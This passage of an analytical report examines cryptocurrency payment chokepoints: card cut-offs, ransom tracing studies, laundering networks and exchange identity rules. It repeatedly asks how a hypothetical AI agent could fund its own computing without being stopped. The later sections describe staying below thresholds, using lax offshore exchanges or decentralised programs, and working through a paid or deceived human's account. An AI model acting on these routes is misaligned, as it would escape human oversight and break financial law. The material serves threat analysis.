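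Liberty Reserve's timing makes it a more plausible cause. The Costa Rican company ran its own digital currency and did little to establish who its customers were. US authorities shut it down in May 2013, four months before CryptoLocker appeared. But Liberty Reserve mattered most for payments between criminals. McCoy and colleagues name it and WebMoney, a service founded in Russia, as ways for spam programmes to pay commissions to their affiliates, while the programmes' customers paid by card. Liberty Reserve's closure could have made criminals more eager to hold bitcoin and use it to pay each other. But the closure didn't remove the vouchers that ransomware victims were using, and it came two years too late to explain Silk Road.

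The argument for an indirect link between cards and ransomware is stronger. Sellers of fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying to remove viruses they don't have, relied on card payments and also came under pressure from the card networks. Some of them may have switched to ransomware when they lost their merchant accounts. Even so, they probably turned to vouchers first, and Bitcoin came later. Criminals could make victims learn an unfamiliar payment system because the victims wanted their files back. Researchers later traced much of the ransom bitcoin to exchanges, so the criminals still relied on intermediaries.

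### WikiLeaks

In December 2010, Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents and had recently begun releasing US diplomatic cables. Donors could still send money to two European bank accounts, a method that Truthout's *Without Credit Card Donations, WikiLeaks Facing Funding Crisis* called cumbersome. From June 2011 they could also send bitcoin.

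The Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity, collected donations for WikiLeaks and published the totals. Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations barely enough to keep servers running* (2013) reports them as more than €1.3 million in 2010, €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012. The totals fell by 89% in the first year and 95% over two years. They would exclude any bitcoin that donors sent directly to WikiLeaks.

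The 2010 total is a poor baseline, however, because donations surged in December. Deseret News' *German foundation paid WikiLeaks 585,000 in 2010* reports that €103,000 arrived through PayPal in the first four days of that month, and another €400,000 by bank transfer over the whole month. In Reuters' *WikiLeaks says blockade threatens its existence* (2011), WikiLeaks counted $135,000 in the 24 hours before the card block and about €7,000 a month afterwards, but this compares its best day with an ordinary month. The foundation's donations averaged about €73,000 a month in 2010, excluding December, and about €12,000 a month in 2011, a fall of 84%. Even this 2010 average may be a high baseline, because the earlier months included some of WikiLeaks' most publicised releases.

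The December transfers also show that many donors were willing to use an inconvenient payment method while the cables were in the news. The bank accounts stayed open in 2011 but received far less money.

In October 2011 WikiLeaks stopped publishing to concentrate on raising money, as DW reported, and its founder, Julian Assange, said it needed $3.5 million for the next year. It raised far less. It spent €660,500 in 2011 and €392,000 in 2012, mostly from reserves, and still published. By 2013, according to Computerworld, donations covered only essentials such as servers.

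Two later events help to separate the effect of the block from fading interest. Visa and MasterCard donations resumed in July 2012 through a French payment company, yet the total for 2012 was half that of 2011, which suggests that the block was no longer the main problem. But in December 2012 a new US charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, began accepting online donations on WikiLeaks' behalf. In *Ten Days and Almost $120,000*, it counted nearly $60,000 for WikiLeaks. At the exchange rate Computerworld used, that is about €47,000, or two-thirds of what the German foundation had received in all of 2012. This shows that people were still willing to give, but the launch brought publicity as well as an easier way to pay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cards.

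### Backpage

On 29 June 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop serving Backpage.com, a US classified advertising site. Both had cut it off by 1 July or shortly afterwards, and Backpage sued Dart. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois made a preliminary finding that the site's adult section consisted overwhelmingly of advertisements for prostitution, including of minors.

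By the court's account, the sheriff's letter, which gets much of the credit for this, was only part of the explanation. American Express had left the adult section in April to protect its reputation, without hearing from Dart. MasterCard had been discussing the site since at least March, and one of Backpage's acquiring banks, Bank Frick in Liechtenstein, decided on 23 June to drop it at the end of July. The letter and a planned press conference made MasterCard and Visa act faster. After the companies had acted, an appeals court ruled against the sheriff, as WILMap's *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County* (2015) summarises.

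Backpage responded by making its advertisements free and promoting bitcoin and credits that customers could buy by post. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, told the court that the company was in immediate financial jeopardy. A member of Dart's staff predicted that it would "likely wither". In December 2015, GBH's *For Sex Industry, Bitcoin Steps In Where Credit Cards Fear To Tread* reported that some people in the sex industry were using bitcoin to get around the cut-off. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a card ban moving people to cryptocurrency.

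Backpage still took some card payments, though. When Ferrer pleaded guilty in 2018, he admitted that the company had disguised card charges and used cryptocurrency processors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Backpage's Co-Founder and CEO, as Well as Several Backpage-Related Corporate Entities*. *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss and Dissolve* (2018), a filing against Backpage, also cites an admission that card processing continued after Visa and MasterCard withdrew. So it is impossible to say how much of the site's later income depended on cryptocurrency.

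Backpage's income is also unclear. A later statement by US senators, in Vote Smart's *Portman, Carper, McCaskill Send DOJ Criminal Referral for Backpage.com*, estimated annual revenue at more than $150 million without explaining whether that included the period after the cut-off. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Ferrer's claim of imminent ruin, but Ferrer was trying to win a lawsuit and the senators were asking for a prosecution. The firmest evidence is that Backpage stayed open for almost three years after the cut-off, until the US government seized it in April 2018, as the US Department of Justice's *Backpage Principals Convicted in $500M Prostitution Enterprises Promotion Scheme* records.

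Others learned from its experience. Bethencourt's *Backpage 'Successor' Laundered $21 Million Through Gift Cards and Bitcoin* describes an indictment of the founder of CityXGuide and dozens of related sites, who registered at least seven web domains on 7 April 2018. Prosecutors said he refused conventional online payments and used gift cards instead. Like Silk Road, his business had no card account to close.

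### What the cases can show about cause

The order of events is the most reliable evidence in these histories, and it is mainly useful for ruling out causes. Losing card payments can't explain Silk Road's use of Bitcoin, and ransomware operators can't have adopted Bitcoin in response to a voucher withdrawal that came later. When the order does fit, as with Liberty Reserve and CryptoLocker, other explanations remain, because Bitcoin was also becoming easier to buy in 2013 and its price was rising fast.

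Comparing income before and after a cut-off is less reliable, because card companies tend to withdraw when publicity is unusually high. That publicity can raise income just before the cut-off, as it did for WikiLeaks, or bring other pressure at the same time, as it did for Backpage. A fair test would need a similar organisation that got the same attention but could still take card payments, and neither case has one.

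Famous cases are also a biased sample. Backpage left a detailed record because it survived long enough to sue and then to face prosecution, while a small business that closes quietly after losing its merchant account leaves almost no record. McCoy and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following many programmes and recording which ones stopped selling. Their comparison supports a causal claim better than the WikiLeaks or Backpage cases can, although it isn't a controlled experiment, since brand owners chose whom to complain about. Accounts vanished soon after complaints, and complaints against one trade closed most of it, while a less thorough campaign against the other left it running.

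The effect of a cut-off may depend on how much trouble the payer will take. This fits all the cases, but there are so few that it is only a hypothesis. People buying pirated software gave up or went elsewhere. WikiLeaks' donors made bank transfers while the story was in the news and then largely stopped. Backpage's advertisers needed customers, so some learned to use bitcoin, and ransomware victims had even more reason to. An agent's human customers might behave like any of these groups, depending on what it sells. When the agent itself pays for computing, it needs the purchase to keep running, and signing a cryptocurrency payment is no harder for software than submitting a card number. Card cut-offs that worked because buyers disliked the alternatives would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would respond to one.

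## Tracing studies of ransom and drug-market money

Criminals who collect ransoms or sell drugs for bitcoin usually want to spend some of the proceeds as ordinary money. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so researchers can follow the payments from address to address and see whether they reach an exchange. If most of the money reaches one, that supports the view that exchanges are a chokepoint, although criminals may use exchanges only for convenience.

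### How tracing works

Suppose a ransomware gang has collected payments at two addresses, A and B, each holding 0.6 bitcoin, and wants to send someone 1 bitcoin. Neither address holds enough, so the gang's wallet software spends from both in a single transaction, which requires a signature from each address's private key. Anyone who reads the ledger can infer that one owner holds both keys. If a later transaction spends from both B and a third address, C, the same inference puts A, B and C in one group, even though no transaction has spent from both A and C.

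The gang's payment leaves 0.2 bitcoin over, ignoring the fee. Bitcoin transactions spend received amounts whole and return the remainder to the sender as change, often at a new address. An outsider sees two receiving addresses and has to guess which one holds the change. If only one of them has appeared on the ledger before, the new one is probably the gang's, and the outsider adds it to the group.

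The group still has no name. To find out where the money went, a researcher opens an account at an exchange and sends a small test deposit to X, an address the exchange provides. The exchange later spends from X, Y and Z in one transaction, so the researcher labels all three addresses as the exchange's. If the gang sent its 1 bitcoin to Y, the researcher now knows which exchange received it. The exchange knows which customer was using Y, and the police can demand that customer's name. The researcher usually can't follow the money any further, because exchanges record trades between their customers in their own books.

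### What can go wrong

The people who sign a transaction together are sometimes strangers. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their payments into one transaction, and each signs only for their own coins. Tracers try to recognise and exclude these transactions, but they can miss some.

Guessing which address received the change is riskier. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, labelled more than 4 million change addresses in their first attempt. A one-time change address shouldn't receive money again, but 13% of these later did. Many of that 13% belonged to customers of Satoshi Dice, a gambling site that pays winnings back to the address that placed the bet. Ignoring those cases cut the apparent error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address cut it to 0.17%.

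Even these few errors caused serious problems, because each wrong link can merge two large groups. The team got a single group of 1.6 million addresses that included both the drug market Silk Road and the major exchange Mt. Gox. They had to exclude more kinds of transaction and remove some links by hand to separate the two.

Tracing can also miss addresses. *Ransomware payments in the Bitcoin ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2019) cites a test of the joint-signature rule on about 37,000 wallets whose true contents were known. On average, the rule found 69% of a wallet's addresses. Estimates of criminal income that rely on the rule will therefore tend to be too low, unless a false link adds somebody else's money.

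### Thefts and Silk Road

Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other Bitcoin businesses, including purchases of coffee and a used CD, and labelled 1,070 addresses by hand. They then grouped addresses, which extended the labels to more than 1.8 million of the 12 million addresses that had appeared on the ledger by April 2013.

They used the labels to follow money from an address that their method attributed to Silk Road, though some Bitcoin users thought it belonged to the operator of a large Ponzi scheme. In the last big withdrawal from the address, the owner moved 158,336 bitcoin and split it into three parts. Each part went through a "peeling chain", in which the owner repeatedly pays out a small amount and moves the rest to a new address. The team followed each chain for 100 payments. Of these 300 payments, 54 went to exchanges, including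 30 to Mt. Gox. Those 54 payments total about 1,400 bitcoin, less than 1% of the withdrawal.

The team also studied seven large thefts and, in six of them, traced some of the stolen coins to exchanges. The amounts were again mostly modest. For example, the thief who took 3,171 bitcoin from the gambling site Betcoin sent 374 to known exchanges. Even a small deposit may be enough for the police to identify the thief, but it can't show that the thief needed an exchange for the rest of the money.

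Meiklejohn and colleagues called exchanges "chokepoints" mainly because the alternatives were small. In 2013, neither mixers nor websites that matched individual buyers with sellers handled enough money to cash out thousands of bitcoins, so the researchers concluded that anyone who wanted to convert large sums had to use an exchange.

Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, estimated the market's sales from buyers' reviews, without tracing any coins. A program collected the site's listings and reviews almost daily from February to July 2012. Silk Road expected buyers to leave a review after each purchase, so Christin multiplied the number of reviews for each item by its price. This gave about $1.22 million in sales a month, of which the operators took about $92,000 in commission. The sales figure is probably an underestimate, because some listings were hidden and a buyer who ordered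 several of an item usually left only one review.

Christin also calculated that Silk Road's sales over the period, 1.3 million bitcoin, equaled 4.5% of the 29.6 million traded on exchanges. If every buyer had bought their bitcoin on an exchange and every seller had then sold it there, these trades would have made up about 9% of exchange trading. But sellers could also spend their bitcoin on Silk Road, and Christin could not measure how many did.

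### Ransomware

Ransom payments are easier to trace, because the criminals have to tell victims where to pay. But the ransomware families Locky and Cerber gave each victim a different address. For *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018), Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues at first couldn't find any victims who had published theirs, so they infected their own machines, collected 60 addresses from the ransom demands, and paid 0.001 bitcoin to each.

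When Locky's operators combined these tiny payments with real ransoms, their joint signatures revealed a group of 7,093 addresses. Any one of the 28 payments to Locky would have been enough to find the group. The method failed with the Sage ransomware because nobody ever moved the small payments the team sent to two of its addresses.

To exclude unrelated payments, Huang and colleagues counted only those that matched known ransom amounts or moved as known ransoms had. They traced $16.3 million from about 19,750 likely victims of five ransomware families over 22 months. Chainalysis, which sells tracing tools and employed one of the study's authors, supplied the names of the exchanges.

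At least $3.2 million in Locky ransomware payments, 41% of everything that left Locky's addresses, went to BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange that US law enforcement later seized. The median ransom left those addresses after 1.6 days. The operators of Cerber, another ransomware family, sent 6.8% of their money to a mixer, where researchers lost track of it.

A year earlier, three members of the same project had reported in a conference presentation, *Tracking desktop ransomware payments*, that 95% of "traced ransoms" were cashed out through BTC-e (Bursztein, McRoberts and Invernizzi, 2017). The slides don't define "traced ransoms". The most likely explanation for the much higher figure is that it includes only ransoms the team had followed to a cash-out service, while the 41% is a share of all the money that left Locky's addresses, wherever it went.

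Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied 35 ransomware families using public labels and software that anyone could inspect. They started from 7,222 addresses, almost all of them Locky's, and found at least $12.8 million in ransoms between 2013 and mid-2017. An early version of the study, *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018), describes how they looked for cash-out points by searching for addresses that had received money at least twice from the same ransomware family. They found 2,077 such addresses but could identify only 163, including 86 that belonged to exchanges, 47 to gambling sites and 12 to mixers.

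The two research teams nearly agreed on Locky's income, at about $7.8 million before Huang's team removed payments that didn't look like ransoms. For CryptoLocker, Paquet-Clouston's team found $520,000 and Huang's team found about $2 million. In the early version of their study, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues attributed the gap to one extra starting address, which led Huang's team to another 3,489. Those addresses received their money between March and October 2016, about two years after police shut CryptoLocker down, so much of the extra $1.5 million may have gone to an imitator. Huang's team left CryptoLocker out of their $16.3 million total.

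The share of money that reached exchanges depends heavily on what each study counted:

| Study | What it followed | Share seen reaching exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Last big withdrawal from the address linked to Silk Road | 0.9% of the money, within 300 payments |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Bitfloor theft, 2012 | 3% of the money |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Betcoin theft, 2012 | 12% of the money |
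| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Bitcoinica theft, May 2012 | 25% of the money |
| Christin | Silk Road sales | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Everything that left Locky's addresses | 41% of the money, at BTC-e alone |
| Bursztein and colleagues | "Traced ransoms" | 95%, at BTC-e alone |
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | Addresses that collected ransoms | 4% of all addresses, 53% of those with a name |

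Most of these shares are minimums, because they don't count money that reached an unlabelled exchange. The two highest, 95% and 53%, may be too high. They probably leave out of the total any money whose destination the researchers couldn't identify, and that money may have gone somewhere other than an exchange.

### Ransoms and laundering in 2025

Most of the recent totals come from Chainalysis. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues warn that companies selling protection against cybercrime have incentives to overstate or understate its extent and rarely publish their methods. Chainalysis revises its figures as it identifies more addresses.

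According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Chainalysis estimated ransomware payments at $820 million in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. But Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it by about 10%. Comparing the first estimates for each year gives a rise of about 1%. A similar revision would bring the 2025 total to about $900 million, and Chainalysis thinks it may eventually pass that amount, so it is not yet clear whether payments fell.

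Chainalysis learns about ransom addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and the companies that help victims respond to attacks, according to the security training company SANS. Some of this information arrives long after the payment. Chainalysis estimates that hackers who sell access to companies' networks were paid $14 million, and it expects this figure to rise as it identifies more accounts, the news site The Record reports. Marrinan (2026) writes in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing companies report only what they can establish with more than 99% confidence, and so miss a lot of criminal money.

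Criminals have also been moving from bitcoin to stablecoins, but unevenly. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities rose 694% in a year, with stablecoins especially popular. Ransomware operators and online drug markets still mostly used bitcoin, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), which notes that stablecoins can be a poor choice for criminals because issuers can freeze them.

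The switch to stablecoins also affects tracing. Most stablecoins move on blockchains such as Ethereum and Tron, where an ordinary payment comes from a single address and leaves no change. The joint-signature rule that all three tracing studies relied on is therefore of little use. Test deposits still work, and tracers can look for other patterns, such as many deposit addresses that forward money to the same exchange wallet. An agent that used one address for all its income and bills would be easy to follow even without grouping addresses.

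### Laundering networks

Some criminals now pay specialists to launder their money. Insurance Journal (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that launderers received at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Some of that growth may reflect better tracing. Ransomware payments equal only about 1% of the 2025 total, so most of the money must come from other crimes.

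About $16.1 billion, or 20%, went through Chinese-language laundering networks. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* puts this at $44 million a day and reports that the networks advertise on Telegram and rely on marketplaces that hold customers' money until a job is done. The networks used a handful of wallets a few years ago and nearly 1,800 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That is an average of about $9 million per wallet. Nobody outside the networks knows how many groups control these wallets, so a small number of groups could run much of the business.

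Unchained's *Chinese Language Networks Now Power a Fifth of Crypto Money Laundering* repeats the statistic that flows of criminal money into Chinese-language laundering networks have grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than flows into centralised exchanges. The networks started from almost nothing, so nearly any growth looks enormous. Growth rates alone can't show whether the networks now receive more criminal money than exchanges do.

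The networks are also only a partial alternative to exchanges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn* describes how some recruit people to rent out their bank accounts or their deposit addresses at mainstream exchanges. Others run their own wallets and services on the blockchain, according to Asia Times, but their main aim is to get the money into the legitimate financial system. An exchange may therefore handle the money without dealing with the criminal who earned it. Its identity check would identify the person who rented out the account, and freezing that account would cost the network some money but leave its other accounts working.

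### Do criminals need exchanges?

If criminals have no other way to get ordinary money, closing the exchanges they use would leave them with coins they can't spend. If those exchanges are merely the cheapest option, closing them would raise the cost of laundering and push the money elsewhere. In either case, much of the money would pass through a few exchanges while they are open. The spam trade also relied on very few banks, yet most drug sellers that lost an account after a complaint soon moved to another bank.

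A thief who leaves stolen coins untouched may still be able to cash them out. One thief stole 3,257 bitcoin by infecting people's computers, and had left 2,857 of them untouched for months when Meiklejohn and colleagues checked. They thought the thief had realised how hard it was to cash out so much. But the thief may have been waiting, like the Betcoin thief, who left the coins alone for 11 months and then started sending some to exchanges in March 2013, when the price was soaring.

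Locky's operators seem to have favored BTC-e by choice rather than necessity. Ransomware victims bought their bitcoin at a wider range of exchanges, including Coinbase in the United States and two in South Korea. Locky's operators could presumably have sold theirs at several exchanges too, but they sent at least 41% of it to BTC-e, perhaps because it asked fewer questions or was easier to use from Russia. This suggests that they could have managed without BTC-e, though not necessarily without any exchange, since their second choice was probably another one.

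Tracing may also exaggerate how much criminals depend on exchanges. Researchers can identify an exchange's addresses by opening an account and making a deposit, but a broker who privately swaps bitcoin for cash is much harder to find, so payments to that broker are counted as "unknown". Studies that report only the money that reached a named service therefore tend to make exchanges look more important than they are.

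The best argument that criminals need exchanges is still that the alternatives are too small, but this applies mainly to large sums. A website that matches individual buyers and sellers may not be able to handle a thief's thousands of bitcoins. The hypothetical agent in the earlier calculation costs $720 a month to run, which is less than many Locky victims paid in a single ransom, and small brokers could easily handle that amount.

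## Identity rules for exchanges and how well they are applied

When tracing leads to an exchange, the police can learn who received the money only if the exchange identified its customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require exchanges to do this, and most countries model their rules on FATF's standards. FATF's Recommendation 15, which it extended to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018, sets out what countries' laws should contain. FATF can't pass laws, but assessors rate each country against the recommendation.

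The FATF recommendation covers exchanges, brokers and companies that hold customers' keys. FATF summarises it as requiring countries to license or register these businesses, supervise them, and punish those that break the rules or operate without a licence.

### From opening an account to making a withdrawal

When a customer opens an account, an exchange typically collects a name, date of birth, address and the number of a passport or similar document. It then verifies these details, often by comparing a photograph of the document with a live picture of the customer's face. If the customer is a company, the exchange may also have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A common threshold is a 25% stake. The exchange also checks the names against sanctions lists.

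An exchange keeps monitoring a customer after the account is open. It predicts how the customer will use the account, and software flags deposits and trades that don't fit. Tracing tools can also show whether a deposit came from a known ransomware address. If staff suspect a crime, they must report it to the authorities without telling the customer.

Withdrawals can fall under the Travel Rule, which requires details of the sender and recipient to accompany a payment. An exchange that sends tokens to another exchange must also send its customer's name and other details. A blockchain payment has no standard field for these details, so exchanges send them through separate messaging systems.

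### US and EU rules

US exchanges have lighter identity duties than banks. The main law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. FinCEN's rules for money transmitters have covered exchanges since 2013, and its 2019 guidance extended them to companies that hold customers' keys and to mixing services that accept and pass on funds. The guidance excluded people who use their own self-custody wallets to pay for goods, and developers who only supply wallet or anonymising software.

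Banks must run a "customer identification program", a formal procedure for verifying everyone who opens an account. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) explains that money transmitters have no such duty. They must still have written procedures for verifying customers, collect identifying details for transfers above $3,000, and verify and record identity for cash transactions above $10,000. The federal rule that requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of company customers doesn't cover money transmitters either. Large US exchanges generally check everyone anyway, partly because some states require it. New York, for example, requires holders of its cryptocurrency licence to run a customer identification program.

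EU Regulation 2023/1113, which has applied since December 2024, extends the Travel Rule to every transfer between exchanges, however small. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. The customer can show this by signing with the wallet's private key, though a signature proves only that the signer has the key. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires exchanges to obtain authorisation in one member state, after which they can operate throughout the EU.

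Another EU law, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027 and will replace much of the national law on money laundering with a single set of rules. It will ban exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts and from handling coins designed to hide who is paying whom. If an exchange can't find a company's beneficial owners, it will have to identify the company's senior managers instead.

| Duty | FATF standard | US exchanges | EU exchanges |
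| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify a one-off customer | Above $1,000 or €1,000 | Depends on the transaction, with specific duties from $3,000 | Any amount from July 2027, with fuller checks from €1,000 |
| Identify a company's beneficial owners | Yes | No general federal duty | Yes |
| Send customer details to the next exchange | Yes, though countries may require less below $1,000 or €1,000 | From $3,000 | Any amount |
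| Check who controls a self-custody wallet | According to risk | No general duty | Above €1,000 |
| Report suspicious transactions | Any amount | From $2,000 | Any amount |

The hypothetical agent that costs $720 a month to run would spend less in a month than the lowest threshold in the table. These thresholds were designed for larger sums, so the check at account opening matters much more for an agent than the checks on individual payments.

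### The GENIUS Act and stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, puts US issuers of payment stablecoins under rules closer to those for banks. In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators jointly proposed that issuers be required to obtain each customer's name, address, identification number, and date of birth or formation before opening an account. A company would not be allowed to give a post office box or virtual office as its physical address.

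FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, from April, that would also require the issuers to monitor customers, report suspicious activity, follow the Travel Rule and keep the technical ability to block and freeze tokens.

A stablecoin issuer would need to be able to freeze its tokens in anyone's wallet, but it would have to identify only the customers it deals with directly. Owning a stablecoin wouldn't by itself make someone a customer. FinCEN and the other regulators considered requiring issuers to identify the people involved in every transfer, but concluded that this would be nearly impossible for issuers and "could potentially cripple the industry". Issuers also wouldn't have to report suspicious activity in transfers between other people.

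An agent that only received and spent stablecoins would not become a customer of the issuer, but one that redeemed them directly with the issuer for dollars might, because the redemption could create an account.

These rules were still proposals when Wolters Kluwer (2026) described them in August. According to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*, the April proposal would take effect 12 months after FinCEN publishes the final rule. Even if that happened at the end of 2026, issuers would have until the end of 2027 to comply.

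### Where the duties stop

FATF's standards mostly place duties on intermediaries. When one self-custody wallet pays another, there is no intermediary to check either side, although sanctions still apply to the people involved. The standards don't cover companies that only make wallets, and the EU's Travel Rule excludes person-to-person transfers that involve no cryptocurrency business.

Governments know little about the size of this gap. In FATF's yearly review (2026), 58 of the 66 countries that rated the risk of such transfers considered it high, but only 31 of 133 countries said they collected and assessed data on them. FATF had earlier tried to measure the transfers itself, but it did not produce a definitive figure because the data from different companies disagreed too much.

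Decentralised exchanges are harder to classify because there may be no company to regulate. Under FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), a service should be regulated if any person has control or sufficient influence over it, even if the authorities can't work out who that person is. Signs of control include the power to change the program, a large share of the profits, and a majority of the votes on how to run the service. A service that nobody controls or sufficiently influences is outside the standards, and the software itself is never a regulated business.

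A US case shows that regulators can act against an organisation that claims to be decentralised. The founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a trading program, handed the program to Ooki DAO, an organisation whose token holders vote on decisions, and advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ooki DAO was a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation. It also depended on human token holders making decisions together. The litigation over Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts, raised related questions about sanctions.

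Few countries have applied these ideas. Of the 142 that answered FATF's questions on decentralised finance, 132 had not identified any service in their territory that qualified for regulation. Four had required licensing or registration, and two had licensed or registered a service. In the United States, the GENIUS Act's definition of a digital asset service provider excludes blockchain protocols and the people who develop them.

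For services that nobody controls, FATF recommends working through the regulated businesses around them, such as stablecoin issuers, ramps, and operators of websites that people use to reach the programs. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* reports that FATF wants regulators to focus on these "choke points". The issuer's ability to freeze stablecoins would matter most for an agent that never needs dollars, since the agent would not need a ramp and could call the program without a website.

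### How countries score

By April 2026, assessors had rated 149 countries and territories on Recommendation 15. They found one compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. Almost two-thirds were in the bottom two groups, compared with 70% a year earlier.

These ratings mainly measure whether a country has the right laws and powers, and are much weaker evidence of what its exchanges do. The Bahamas, the only country rated compliant, received its rating in 2022. In November of that year FTX, a large exchange based there, collapsed after misusing its customers' money. The rating didn't cover that kind of fraud, but the case shows that a country's rating can reveal little about a particular exchange.

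Recommendation 15 is scored in nine parts. Countries did worst on the part covering preventive measures, which include customer checks and the Travel Rule. Only 43 of the 149 countries fully or mostly met it. They did best on international cooperation, where 87 fully or mostly met the requirements.

FATF also surveys jurisdictions about their own progress, and the answers are more favorable. FATF (2026) announced in July that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed Travel Rule laws, up from 73% in 2025. But the number with such laws rose only from 85 to 91, while the number answering the question fell from 117 to 109. The 91 make up 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network. Fifty-five of them had not yet issued any findings or taken any other supervisory action over the rule. The other 36, or 18% of the network, report having done so.

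The gap looks smaller when measured by money than by number of countries. FATF separately lists its members and other places with important cryptocurrency markets, which together account for about 97% of the global market. Most of those that allow exchanges have passed the Travel Rule. Argentina, Cambodia and Vietnam are among the exceptions, and Thailand was still working on it. However, an agent with small bills might need only one exchange that asks customers for little identification, provided it can pay out money that the agent's suppliers accept.

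Offshore exchanges, which serve customers in countries where they have no office, make this easier. Of the 114 countries that answered a question about licensing, 43 said they required at least some of these exchanges to register. Other countries may find it hard to act against a company with no local staff or property. Authorities have issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores and restricted offshore exchanges' access to local banks.

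Some offshore exchanges also get access to bank money through accounts at licensed exchanges, where they pose as ordinary retail customers. The licensed exchange then handles trades for many customers through what appears to be one customer's account. FATF notes that these accounts often trade far more than a retail customer would, which can alert the licensed exchange. An agent that converts $720 a month would not trade enough to stand out.

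Countries that ban exchanges still have to enforce the ban. In the 2026 survey, 21 countries said they prohibited cryptocurrency businesses entirely, and 16 of them reported acting against businesses that operated illegally. FATF worries that more countries are choosing bans they may not be able to enforce.

### Binance and OKX

Two of the world's largest exchanges ran for years without proper identity checks. Binance, the largest, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. According to the US Department of Justice, many customers could open accounts and trade with only an email address. Binance began requiring full identification from all new customers in August 2021, four years after it opened.

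FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, including some linked to ransomware and terrorist groups. Binance also had poor sanctions checks and matched US customers' trades with those of customers in Iran. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and served a four-month prison sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

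The company behind OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $500 million. OKX had officially barred US customers since 2017, but prosecutors said it kept seeking them out and that US customers made more than $1 trillion in transactions. In one case, an employee advised a prospective US customer to give false details. Prosecutors linked the exchange to more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds.

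Neither Seychelles, where OKX's operating company is registered, nor OKX's own written policy had stopped the exchange from serving customers it claimed to exclude. Assessors rated Seychelles largely compliant in 2026, but that was after OKX's guilty plea and may reflect new laws, so the rating doesn't show that they missed the problem.

The cases show that weak identity checks lasted for years at exchanges that handled a large share of the world's cryptocurrency trading, so a written rule isn't necessarily an effective barrier. US prosecutors could still punish companies based abroad, because those companies had US customers and wanted to keep doing business. Both exchanges now require identification. A smaller exchange with no US customers would have less to fear from US prosecutors, and cases against the biggest companies don't show how many such exchanges exist.

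### Whose account is it?

An AI agent can't pass an identity check as itself. FinCEN's regulations define a "person" as an individual, one of several kinds of organisation, such as a company or partnership, or any other entity the law recognises as having a legal personality. US law doesn't recognise software as having one. It allows a program to make a contract without human review, but the contract binds the person or company that uses the program.

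FinCEN's proposed rule for stablecoin issuers covers customers that aren't legal persons, and gives a civic club as an example. The individual who opens the account for the club becomes the customer. If an issuer treated an agent the same way, it would record the person who opened the account and have no separate record of the agent.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, reaches a similar conclusion about regulated finance as a whole. An agent would have to open an account and pass identity checks, and someone would have to decide who is liable for its actions, so the legal party remains a person or an institution. Programs on a blockchain can already trade from their own addresses without these steps. Gong therefore expects agents to first deal with each other on a significant scale in decentralised finance.

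An agent that needs an exchange has to use an account in somebody else's name. The account holder might be a willing developer who set the agent up, or someone who takes a fee, like the people who rent their accounts to money launderers. The exchange's identity check then works as intended, because it identifies a real person whom the police can question and the exchange can refuse to serve. The weakness is in the search for a beneficial owner, which rests on the assumption that a human is ultimately in control. An exchange that finds the owner has met its duty, even if that person never makes a decision about the money.

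The owner might instead have been deceived, perhaps by an offer of remote work that involves handling payments. Their documents are genuine and their face matches, so they pass the identity check. The exchange would have to notice that the payments didn't fit the customer. Automated trading alone wouldn't raise suspicion, since exchanges have long let customers connect trading software to their accounts.

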